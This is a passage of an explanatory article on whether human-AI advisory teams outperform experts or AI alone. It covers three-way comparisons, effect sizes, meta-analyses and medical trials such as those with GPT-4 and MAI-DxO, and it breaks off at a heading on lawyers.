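# Human-AI teams in advisory work: why team performance and client trust depend on how the team is arranged

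## What is a hybrid advisory team, and how is it compared with its members?

A hybrid advisory team is made up of at least one human professional and at least one AI system that together advise somebody else. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with image-recognition software and a lawyer who prepares an opinion with a language model, the kind of text-writing program behind ChatGPT. As such teams spread through medicine, law and finance, they raise the practical question of whether an organisation can tell from the separate performance of its professionals and its AI how good their joint advice will be, and whether clients will trust it.

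In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) staged a course-advising session in an experiment on trust. A student is choosing courses for the coming semester, and the human adviser overlooks one that breaks the programme's rules. An AI system that monitors the session flags the course, the adviser corrects the plan, and the student leaves with a valid schedule.

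The session gives the student evidence about the adviser, the AI and the team. The oversight counts against the adviser, the flag counts in favour of the AI, and the valid schedule is a success of the two together. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single session, and a program that flagged every second course would have had a fair chance of catching this mistake too. How much credit the adviser deserves for the catch depends on how the team is arranged. If the AI runs automatically, the adviser did nothing to bring about the catch, but an adviser who habitually runs the AI before signing off deserves part of the credit. The student also doesn't know the rules, and so can't confirm that the flag was right.

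### Members, roles and configurations

The adviser in this scene is the *expert*, the human professional who gives the advice, as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser does elsewhere. The term describes a job and doesn't imply accuracy, so it applies to the human even when the AI performs better. The student is the *client*, the person who receives the advice, as a patient does. The expert and the AI produce the advice together as a *hybrid team*, which may include more than one expert or AI but does not include the client.

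A team's *configuration* is who is in the team, who judges first, who sees whose answer, who checks and who decides. An organisation has six roles to assign.

| Role | What its holder does | In the scheduling case |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Answers the question before anyone else | The adviser, who passes the invalid course |
| Second opinion | Judges the same case afresh | Nobody |
| Checking | Searches an existing answer for errors | The AI |
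| Tie-breaking | Settles a disagreement between two judgements | Nobody; the adviser accepts the flag |
| Final decision | Fixes the advice that goes out | The adviser |
| Delivery | Gives the advice to the client and explains it | The adviser |

One member can hold several roles, a role can stay empty, and roles can move between members. For example, the AI could draft the schedule and the adviser check it, or each could draft one separately and a second adviser settle any differences. These arrangements might not produce equally good schedules, even though the people and the software hardly change.

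Researchers have mostly studied *AI-as-advisor* teams, in which the AI makes a recommendation and a human accepts or rejects it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that humans made the final decision, after input from the AI, in more than 95% of the systems. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found a similar pattern when they sorted 54 experimental studies into five types by how the members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led and how they communicated. The largest type, with 18 studies, is the "AI Assistant", in which one AI makes a recommendation and then one human, who could have done the whole task alone, decides.

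That type comes closest to advisory work. The other four are quite different and include a human pilot and photographer who fly reconnaissance missions with an AI navigator, a human and an AI who each control part of a kitchen in a video game, and players who share the same job in a game of car football. Researchers call all of these human-AI teams, but a lesson about shared leadership from the football game is a poor guide to an arrangement in which one human has sole charge. Hughes and Habli searched only for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so their proportions do not describe every study of AI assistance. Hardly any of the experiments they reviewed involve a client. Serving another person, as opposed to solving a problem or steering a vehicle, appeared once among the human roles and once among the AI roles.

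Hughes and Habli also doubt that the AI in the Assistant type is more than a tool. Measuring advice does not require settling this doubt, because a hybrid team only has to produce the advice jointly, whether or not anyone regards the software as a colleague.

### The client's position

Clients usually cannot check the advice they receive, so they have to judge the adviser instead. Philosophers call this position *epistemic dependence*. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes it as a layperson having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something. The layperson's reasons concern the expert and do not establish the claim itself. The layperson has not carried out the inquiry, may lack the training or talent for it, and may be unable to weigh or even follow the expert's evidence. In Hardwig's example, a patient who suspects a doctor of incompetence would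 generally need to know what doctors know to settle the matter.

The patient can ask other doctors. That helps, but as Hardwig pointed out, it only lengthens the chain of reliance, because the patient now depends on one doctor's judgement of another. An AI that checks an adviser lengthens the chain in the same way. When the flag appears, the student, who still doesn't know the rules, has to decide whether the AI does.

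Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, resisted the conclusion that such reliance must be blind. A juror who did not see a crime cannot check a witness's story against their own memory, but can learn whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman asked whether a novice has comparable ways of assessing an intellectual expert. One way would be to look at accuracy that someone else has measured for the expert, the AI or the team, so it matters to clients how researchers run their comparisons.

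Economists call a service a *credence good* when the buyer cannot adequately judge its quality because only the seller knows what the buyer needed. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) studied experimental markets in which each client has a big or a small problem and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment solves both, while a cheap one solves only the small problem. Without rules, an expert can supply the cheap treatment, charge the high price and leave a big problem unsolved. Markets between humans became more efficient when a liability rule obliged experts to solve the problem, but not when clients could verify which treatment they had received.

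The experts in this game diagnose every problem perfectly, so the result is about honesty and doesn't cover honest mistakes such as the course adviser's. It shows why it matters that someone is accountable for advice the client cannot inspect. In most professions that person is the expert, who in a hybrid team may be accountable for a judgement that came partly from software.

### Why a comparison needs three arms

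To find out what a team adds, researchers have to measure experts alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. This is a *three-way comparison*, and each condition is an arm of the study. *Augmentation* means the team does better than the human alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means the team does better than either the human or the AI alone.

Suppose that an expert alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, the AI gets 85 right, and the expert with the AI's advice gets 82 right. The team does better than the expert but worse than the AI, so it shows augmentation without synergy. The advice could have corrected five of the expert's errors and led the expert to drop three correct answers. Accepting wrong AI advice, as in those three cases, is *over-reliance*. Because the team finished three cases below the AI, the expert must also have rejected correct advice at least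 three times, which is *under-reliance*.

Leaving out any of the three arms (expert alone, AI alone or team) changes the conclusion. Without the AI-alone arm, researchers would see the expert's score rise from 80 to 82 with the AI's help and could reasonably recommend the AI as an aid, but they wouldn't learn that it scored 85 by itself. Without the expert-alone arm, they would see only that the team scored 82, below the AI's 85. They would miss the expert's improvement, which matters most where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Without the team arm, they would have to guess the team's score from the expert's 80 and the AI's 85.

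The guess can be badly wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which online workers did different tasks with help from an AI that was equally accurate on each task and used the same interface. Two of these tasks appear below, next to the invented example.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Combined | Combined minus human | Combined minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
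| Invented example | 80% | 85% | 82% | +2 | −3 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The team in the hotel-review task showed more augmentation, or gain over unaided humans, but only the team in the bird task showed synergy by outperforming both its members. Measuring only the gain over unaided humans would therefore rank the two teams in the wrong order.

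Most studies, however, do not test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents compile and update, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of these comparisons included the AI by itself. The average result was again augmentation without synergy, but the finding on synergy comes only from that small subset, which may also differ from the rest in other ways. The three-way design also cannot handle a task that neither member can do alone.

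### Reading Hedges' g

Studies score performance in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes taken or a grader's mark. Reviewers put the results on one scale with *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. They subtract one average from the other, then divide by the standard deviation pooled over both groups (Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan, 2024, *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*).

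Suppose a group of experts averages 80% alone and 82% with the AI, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standardised gain is 2/8, or 0.25. If the AI alone scores 85%, with the same spread, the team's result relative to the AI is −3/8, or about −0.38. Hedges' version of this measure shrinks each figure slightly, because small samples exaggerate standardised differences. The correction is about 4% with ten people in each group and less than 0.5% with a hundred.

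The value of g therefore depends on how much people vary as well as how much they improve. If the experts had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same 2-point gain would have given a g of 0.5, twice as large. A common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for researchers, treats these cut-offs as arbitrary and notes that a reliable reduction in suicides would matter greatly even at 0.1. The primer also mentions a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 makes that chance about 64%. Gallardo‐Gómez and colleagues recommend converting g back to familiar units. Here, multiplying −0.38 by 8 points gives the 3-point loss.

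Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as error rate or completion time, so that a positive g always favours the first-named group. They caution that putting speed and accuracy on a common scale does not mean that gains in each are equally valuable.

### Accuracy, trust and accountability

All of these calculations concern performance. The student's schedule was accurate because it obeyed the rules. The calculations don't cover trust, such as whether the student would consult the same adviser again, or accountability, such as who would have had to answer for a delayed graduation if nobody had caught the error.

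*Perceived trustworthiness* is how much clients think an adviser, an AI or a team deserves trust, regardless of its actual accuracy. Goldman similarly distinguished being an expert from being widely believed to be one. Clients' trust affects what they do with the team's advice. It is separate from the expert's trust in the AI, which affects how often the expert takes the AI's advice and therefore how accurate the team is.

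For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full. Judging by titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like direct evidence, but 36 of those did not qualify. Some of the confusion comes from the word "team". A reviewer could easily average a study of endoscopists who view videos of lesions with AI support, which is evidence about medical advice, with a study of doctors and nurses who work with an AI in a simulated intensive care unit, which is evidence about teamwork. Shi and colleagues also want researchers who study trust to specify whether they mean trust in the AI, a human teammate, the mixed team or the organisation behind it. They deliberately chose papers that would expose faulty comparisons, so their counts are not estimates for the whole field.

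Accountability is harder to measure because it is a relation between people, which a score cannot capture. Shi and colleagues argue that keeping a log of the AI's output is not enough to create accountability. Someone must be able to see the log and question, correct or sanction the decision, and it must be clear who had control. Trust ratings are a weak substitute for measuring accountability directly. Kim and colleagues used such ratings to infer whom their participants held responsible, and acknowledge that they never asked them.

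Only 20 of the 86 papers in the audit specified who could see the AI's output. This detail could matter a good deal to the student. If only the adviser sees the flag, the schedule is just as valid as if both had seen it, but the student never learns that anyone made a mistake.

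## Do experts with AI beat the better of the two alone?

On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better at the task. This finding comes from two large *meta-analyses*, studies that statistically pool the results of many experiments. The same three researchers carried out both, using almost entirely separate sets of papers.

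AI agents compile and update the newer review, AutoAnalysis. In its run of 26 October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effect sizes, all from experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. Each effect size is one comparison expressed as Hedges' g, and a single experiment can supply several. For the older review, from 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues gathered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on non-generative systems.

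| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Data behind the second comparison | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which give the plausible range for the true average. None of them includes zero. With the 8-point standard deviation from the earlier example, the 2026 averages would mean that the team scored about 4 points higher than the human alone and about 3 points lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. Subtracting one 2026 figure from the other wouldn't show how far the AI was ahead of the humans, because the first figure comes from 451 experiments and the second from only 54.

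In the older data, teams' losses against the better of the two alone seemed to be disappearing. The average result was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously interpret as possible progress. The −0.35 in AutoAnalysis does not suggest that the improvement carried over to generative AI, but the tasks and participants differ too much for a direct comparison.

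### How AI agents compiled AutoAnalysis

Vaccaro and colleagues set the eligibility rules, search strategy and main analyses in advance, then had AI agents do most of the work. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be written in English, and report an experiment with performance figures for people working alone and with generative AI.

The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve existing reviews. For each paper that qualified, an agent collected the works that the paper cited and those that cited it, which brought the total to 15,495 records. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and copied out the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. The cycle repeats on a schedule, and each new search starts from the newly accepted papers.

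The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. They also built an auditing agent on a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and had it redo a random sample of 30 decisions per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose data it checked. All the full-text disagreements occurred because the auditor couldn't open the paper, so they mostly reflect gaps in the audit rather than mistakes in the review.

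Finding no errors in a sample of only 30 papers is statistically compatible with errors in almost one paper in ten. If the 10% disagreement over screening held for all 15,495 records, about 1,500 would be in dispute, though the full-text stage rejected most papers that passed screening. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Overlooking AI-alone scores would be the most serious error, because so few experiments support the result on synergy.

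Smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, so the 0.53 gain may be too high. The comparison with the better of the two showed no clear pattern of this kind, but it was sensitive to a few extreme results. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still reliably below zero. It is therefore more certain that there is a loss than how large it is.

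### Where teams gain and where they lose

Because an average can hide large differences between kinds of task and team, meta-analysts test *moderators*, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects. The main moderators from the 2024 meta-analysis are below, with confidence intervals for synergy.

| Feature of the study | Compared with the human alone (augmentation) | Compared with the better of the two (synergy) |
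|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | +0.74 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Human stronger alone | +0.40 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision task | +0.65 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation task | +0.52 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI gave an explanation | +0.62 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| AI gave no explanation | +0.65 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

These are all correlations across studies. Experiments with a stronger AI also differed in their tasks, participants and interfaces, and the analysis tested one feature at a time. The same limits apply to AutoAnalysis, where Vaccaro and colleagues also did not correct for the number of features they tested.

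Whether the human or the AI was stronger made the largest difference to synergy. People improved more on their own performance when the AI was stronger (0.74) than when they were (0.40), but they started below the AI's level and did not reach it. The higher synergy with a weaker AI in the first two rows therefore doesn't mean that people benefit more from a weaker AI. When the human is stronger, the better of the two is the human, so both columns in that row measure the same gain, and the small difference between them comes from the statistical model. AutoAnalysis again found larger augmentation where the AI was stronger.

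Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people with a stronger AI fall short of it because those who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it is wrong. The bird and hotel-review tasks described earlier fit this idea, since the team showed synergy only on the birds, where the workers were better than the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a related "dominance trap" in clinical data, where people make fewer corrections when the AI's lead is large.

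The results also depended on the type of task. In a decision task, such as a diagnosis, people choose among set options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a report. Teams did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks and better on creation tasks. The difference between the task types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, and it was based on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well. The relative strength of humans and AI may also be part of the reason, since in AutoAnalysis the AI alone clearly outperformed humans on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. Advisers do both kinds of work. For example, a doctor may reach a diagnosis and then write a letter explaining it.

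AutoAnalysis also linked a division of labour, in which the human and the AI handle different parts of a task, to greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature made no real difference, and 0.031 is weak evidence when researchers test many features. The 2024 meta-analysis contained only three experiments that split the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features of a patient's case, and the AI then assessed the patient with 93% accuracy, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI handled the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Dividing the work doesn't help if the AI gets the part that people do better.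 In the third experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

Two other features in AutoAnalysis were associated only with augmentation, the gain over people's unaided performance. People gained more when the AI explained its output, whereas explanations had made no significant difference to either outcome in 2024. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less than other participants. Professionals might therefore gain more than crowdworkers, but the other participants were not all professionals.

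### Did participants have a chance to learn?

The negative average might reflect how researchers run these experiments as much as any limit on what people and AI can do together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants could have learned when to believe the AI. In a typical study, people attended one session without practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included *outcome feedback*, which tells participants the right answers as they go along.

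Feedback could matter because someone who repeatedly sees the AI fail on one kind of case can start to overrule it on those cases. It could also make explanations more useful, because a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can look the same as one of a right answer until the reader learns how the case ended.

The estimates lean in this direction. The table compares the team's result with that of the better of the two alone and gives the 95% credible intervals that Berger and colleagues calculated. Under their statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

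| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI gave explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | No clear sign of one |

The only effect whose interval excludes zero is the loss for explanations without feedback (−0.31). The gain for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes and could be zero. There is stronger evidence that the two conditions differ. Among conditions with explanations, the data were about 21 times more probable if feedback mattered than if it didn't. Across all conditions, that ratio was only 2.4.

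Something other than feedback could explain the difference. Two of the papers that gave feedback are especially prominent, together contributing 84 effect sizes to the 2024 meta-analysis. In one of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants classified beer and Amazon reviews and answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give synergy a chance, and all the teams beat both members. Yet explanations did not significantly improve on displaying the AI's confidence, because the explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. At least in these experiments, well-matched partners may have contributed more to synergy than explanations did.

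Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding the 2024 moderators to their analysis one at a time, and the effects kept their direction in all 12 versions. A combination of features could still explain the effects, and no study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. They call for experiments that do. They also think their estimates could be too low, because people may learn over the course of a study, but most studies average early and late cases together.

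Even if feedback produces synergy, advisers may get little feedback. Berger and colleagues point out that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A lawyer can wait years for a ruling on a contract clause, and a doctor may never hear from a patient who went elsewhere. An organisation might have to supply the feedback itself, for instance by having staff practise on old cases with known outcomes.

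### Is the better of the two a fair yardstick?

The argument for this yardstick is that if performance is all that matters and either member could do the job alone, an organisation gains nothing from a team that can't beat its better member. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue against using synergy alone as the gold standard. One of their objections is that it depends on knowing the correct answers. Researchers can work out afterwards which member was better, but someone still deciding a case cannot.

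The 2024 data give some idea of how much this hindsight matters. An organisation that couldn't tell which member was better at each task might always use humans or always use the AI. On average, teams outperformed humans alone by 0.64 and the AI alone by 0.30, although the interval for the second figure ran from −0.03 to 0.62 and so just included zero. Teams did clearly worse only when compared with the stronger member in each experiment, which was the AI in two thirds of the comparisons. That result is less discouraging for an organisation that has no idea which member is stronger than for one that can test both on past cases.

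Picking the better of the two after measuring them also biases the comparison slightly against teams. Suppose the human, the AI and the team are all truly 80% accurate, and that random error in measuring the human and the AI has a standard deviation of 3 points. The higher of their two measured scores will average about 81.7%, so the team will seem 1.7 points worse even though it is equally accurate. The bias is negligible if the human or the AI is truly 10 points ahead of the other, so it can't explain the teams' large losses in experiments where the AI had a clear lead. It could matter in small studies where the human and the AI are evenly matched.

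The human baseline is also usually an average over many people. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants who saw a language model's suggestions scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the language model and people without its suggestions. (All of them could use a conventional stock-planning algorithm.) This 10% gain is a clear case of synergy on average, but it doesn't establish that the most skilled participants did better with the model than they would have without it.

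Ferrario and colleagues also object that the measure is relative and ignores time and effort. A team that gets 60% of cases right shows synergy if its members get 55% and 58% right alone, while a team that gets 97% right does not if the AI alone gets 98%. A tiny gain counts the same as a large one, even if it took twice as long, and a team can improve overall while doing worse for one group of clients. They would still record synergy, but as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable at a particular task, alongside how stable the team is when the AI changes and how much effort it requires.

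For high-stakes advice, the most pressing objection came from a referee of the 2024 paper, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people supervise an AI in radiology or bail decisions to guard against rare, serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 diagnoses right but two of its five errors are fatal, while a doctor working with it gets 93 right and makes no fatal error. The team is less accurate than the AI alone, but most patients would still choose it. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by how serious they are. Average accuracy can miss this benefit of human supervision, but the pooled averages also don't show whether supervisors actually catch the rare errors.

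Another referee thought the easier comparison, against the human alone, made the teams look too good. Vaccaro and colleagues had called a gain on that comparison "weak synergy". They renamed it "augmentation" after the referee pointed out that people using Google or Word would show such a gain too.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a different benchmark, the best result that a perfectly rational agent could reach with the information in both the human's and the AI's judgements. This can distinguish between two teams that only match their better member. One team may have had nothing to gain because its weaker member knew nothing that the stronger one didn't. In the other, the weaker member may have been right about exactly the cases that the stronger one got wrong, but the team didn't use that knowledge.

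### How far the averages apply to advisers

Results vary between experiments far more than chance would produce. The I² statistic estimates the percentage of this variation that comes from real differences between studies. For synergy, it was 97.7% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in AutoAnalysis. In the 2024 data, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 around their average of −0.23. If they follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten are above zero, meaning the team beat its better member. The raw counts are similar, with the team ahead in 140 of 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy. A hospital that adopts an AI system therefore can't assume that its team will do worse than the better member alone, even though the average team did.

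An advisory firm can't assume that its staff resemble the participants in these studies. Crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis. The rest came from a mix of participants that included students and doctors, and the pooled result of −0.23 combines experts and non-experts. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 effect sizes as coming from artificial settings, such as laboratories or online platforms, rather than routine practice. Participants also worked on only one task at a time, whereas advisers usually have several cases open at once and deal with clients who can ask questions, leave things out or refuse the advice.

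AutoAnalysis's results also come from older models than the ones professionals now use, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. A referee predicted in 2023 that teams would rarely beat the AI alone as the technology improved. If the pattern by relative strength continues to hold, newer models will help professionals improve more on their unaided performance, but the AI alone will also be harder to beat.

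## What have trials in medicine, law, finance and consulting found?

Trials with doctors, law students and consultants mostly match the pooled averages. Access to AI usually improves people's work, but when researchers also test the AI alone, it usually does at least as well as the people using it. Several medical trials compare doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. The main experiments in law and consulting didn't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether the participants added anything to its work.

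### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps such as tests. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked every part, so the score covers the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

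Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The AI-alone result comes from only 18 answers (three runs through six cases), and GPT-4's true lead over doctors without it could be from 2 to 30 points. The model also had human help. Clinicians had selected and written up the relevant facts of each case, and a researcher pasted in the whole text with carefully tested instructions. The doctors who used GPT-4 in the trial had to work out for themselves what to ask it.

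Goh and colleagues suggested that training in how to prompt the model might close the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations, such as doctors sticking to their first impression or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

A second trial by the same group was more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; final version in Nature Medicine, 2025) tested 92 doctors on management decisions, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule or keep watching it. Half of them again had GPT-4. Such decisions often have no single right answer, so expert panels wrote marking schemes that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4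 alone 43.7%.

The gain was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) after adjustment for differences between cases and doctors. This is about 0.4 standard deviations of the case scores, a little below the average gain of 0.53 in AutoAnalysis. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could come from writing more, since the graders didn't deduct points for wrong answers.

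*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) also had all three arms. Two doctors read each of 302 difficult published cases. One could use search engines and standard medical resources, and the other could also use a Google model tuned for diagnosis. The score here is the percentage of cases in which the first ten diagnoses listed included the correct one.

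| Trial | Model | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the model's lead that the doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | Tuned PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The last column divides the doctors' improvement by the model's lead over doctors working without it. These shares are rough because each depends on two uncertain differences, but they show that a larger lead didn't always produce a larger improvement. GPT-4 led by 18 points on diagnosis, where doctors using it improved by 2 points, and by 8 points on management, where they improved by about 7. None of the three trials showed synergy.

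*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review for surgeons, cautions against concluding from the two GPT-4 trials that AI helps doctors more with treatment than with diagnosis, because the trials also differed in the information available, the scoring and how doctors interacted with the model.

There is some evidence that the way doctors and AI interact affects how well doctors diagnose. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's. Doctors scored 82% to 85%, close to the 87% the AI scored alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) likewise found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected how accurately doctors diagnosed cases from medical images.

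### How strong AI has become alone

Researchers have since tested stronger models against doctors, but usually without including a group of doctors working with the AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight studies. Three are the trials in the table above. The other five, including all four from 2026, compare AI alone with doctors alone.

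In one of the 2026 studies, Brodeur and colleagues gave the cases from both of Goh's trials to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 97% on diagnosis, compared with 92% for GPT-4, and 89% on management, about twice GPT-4's score. The doctors who had matched GPT-4 on management would be about 46 points behind o1. A team using o1 would presumably have scored higher too, but the study didn't test one.

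The AI's lead was much smaller on real emergency cases. In 76 of them, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors. That is a lead of about 12 points, compared with 23 on the prepared diagnostic cases and 55 on the management cases. The measures differ, so the messier information in hospital records may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a large lead on prepared cases is a poor estimate of the lead an AI would have in a clinic.

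Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, a more realistic task than answering questions about a finished summary. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians in a study that Science published in October 2026. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reported that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. Park also reported that the system scored 80% and doctors 47% on data from American emergency admissions.

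The study didn't test doctors working with MAI-DxO, so it doesn't show how well they would do together. It does show how much doctors' scores depend on what they may consult. The 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, reported 80% for the system and 20% for doctors, a ratio of four to one. In the newer study, where doctors could use reference materials, the ratio was 2.3 to one. The choice of doctors also matters. According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and the study included neither. A clinical study with real patients has begun at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

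Average accuracy can hide serious errors. The Nature Medicine comment describes NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Showing that doctors catch such errors would need a separate trial, like the studies of AI safety nets in clinics and of breast screening.

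### Patients with a chatbot and no doctor

Some people consult an AI without involving a professional. Studying this arrangement tests whether an AI's knowledge reaches the person who needs it, though it isn't a hybrid team because it has no expert. In a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

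When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The trial tested the models alone, people using the models, and a control group, and the combination showed neither synergy nor augmentation.

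In the transcripts, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In the rest it didn't, often because people left out symptoms. More of the failures happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when people didn't include it in their own answer. Chatbots typically suggested several conditions, and a layperson has little basis for choosing among them.

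A doctor would probably avoid some of both losses, because doctors know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to discard. But Goh's diagnostic trial suggests that medical training doesn't remove the problem, since most of GPT-4's lead also disappeared in that trial.

### Lawyers with AI

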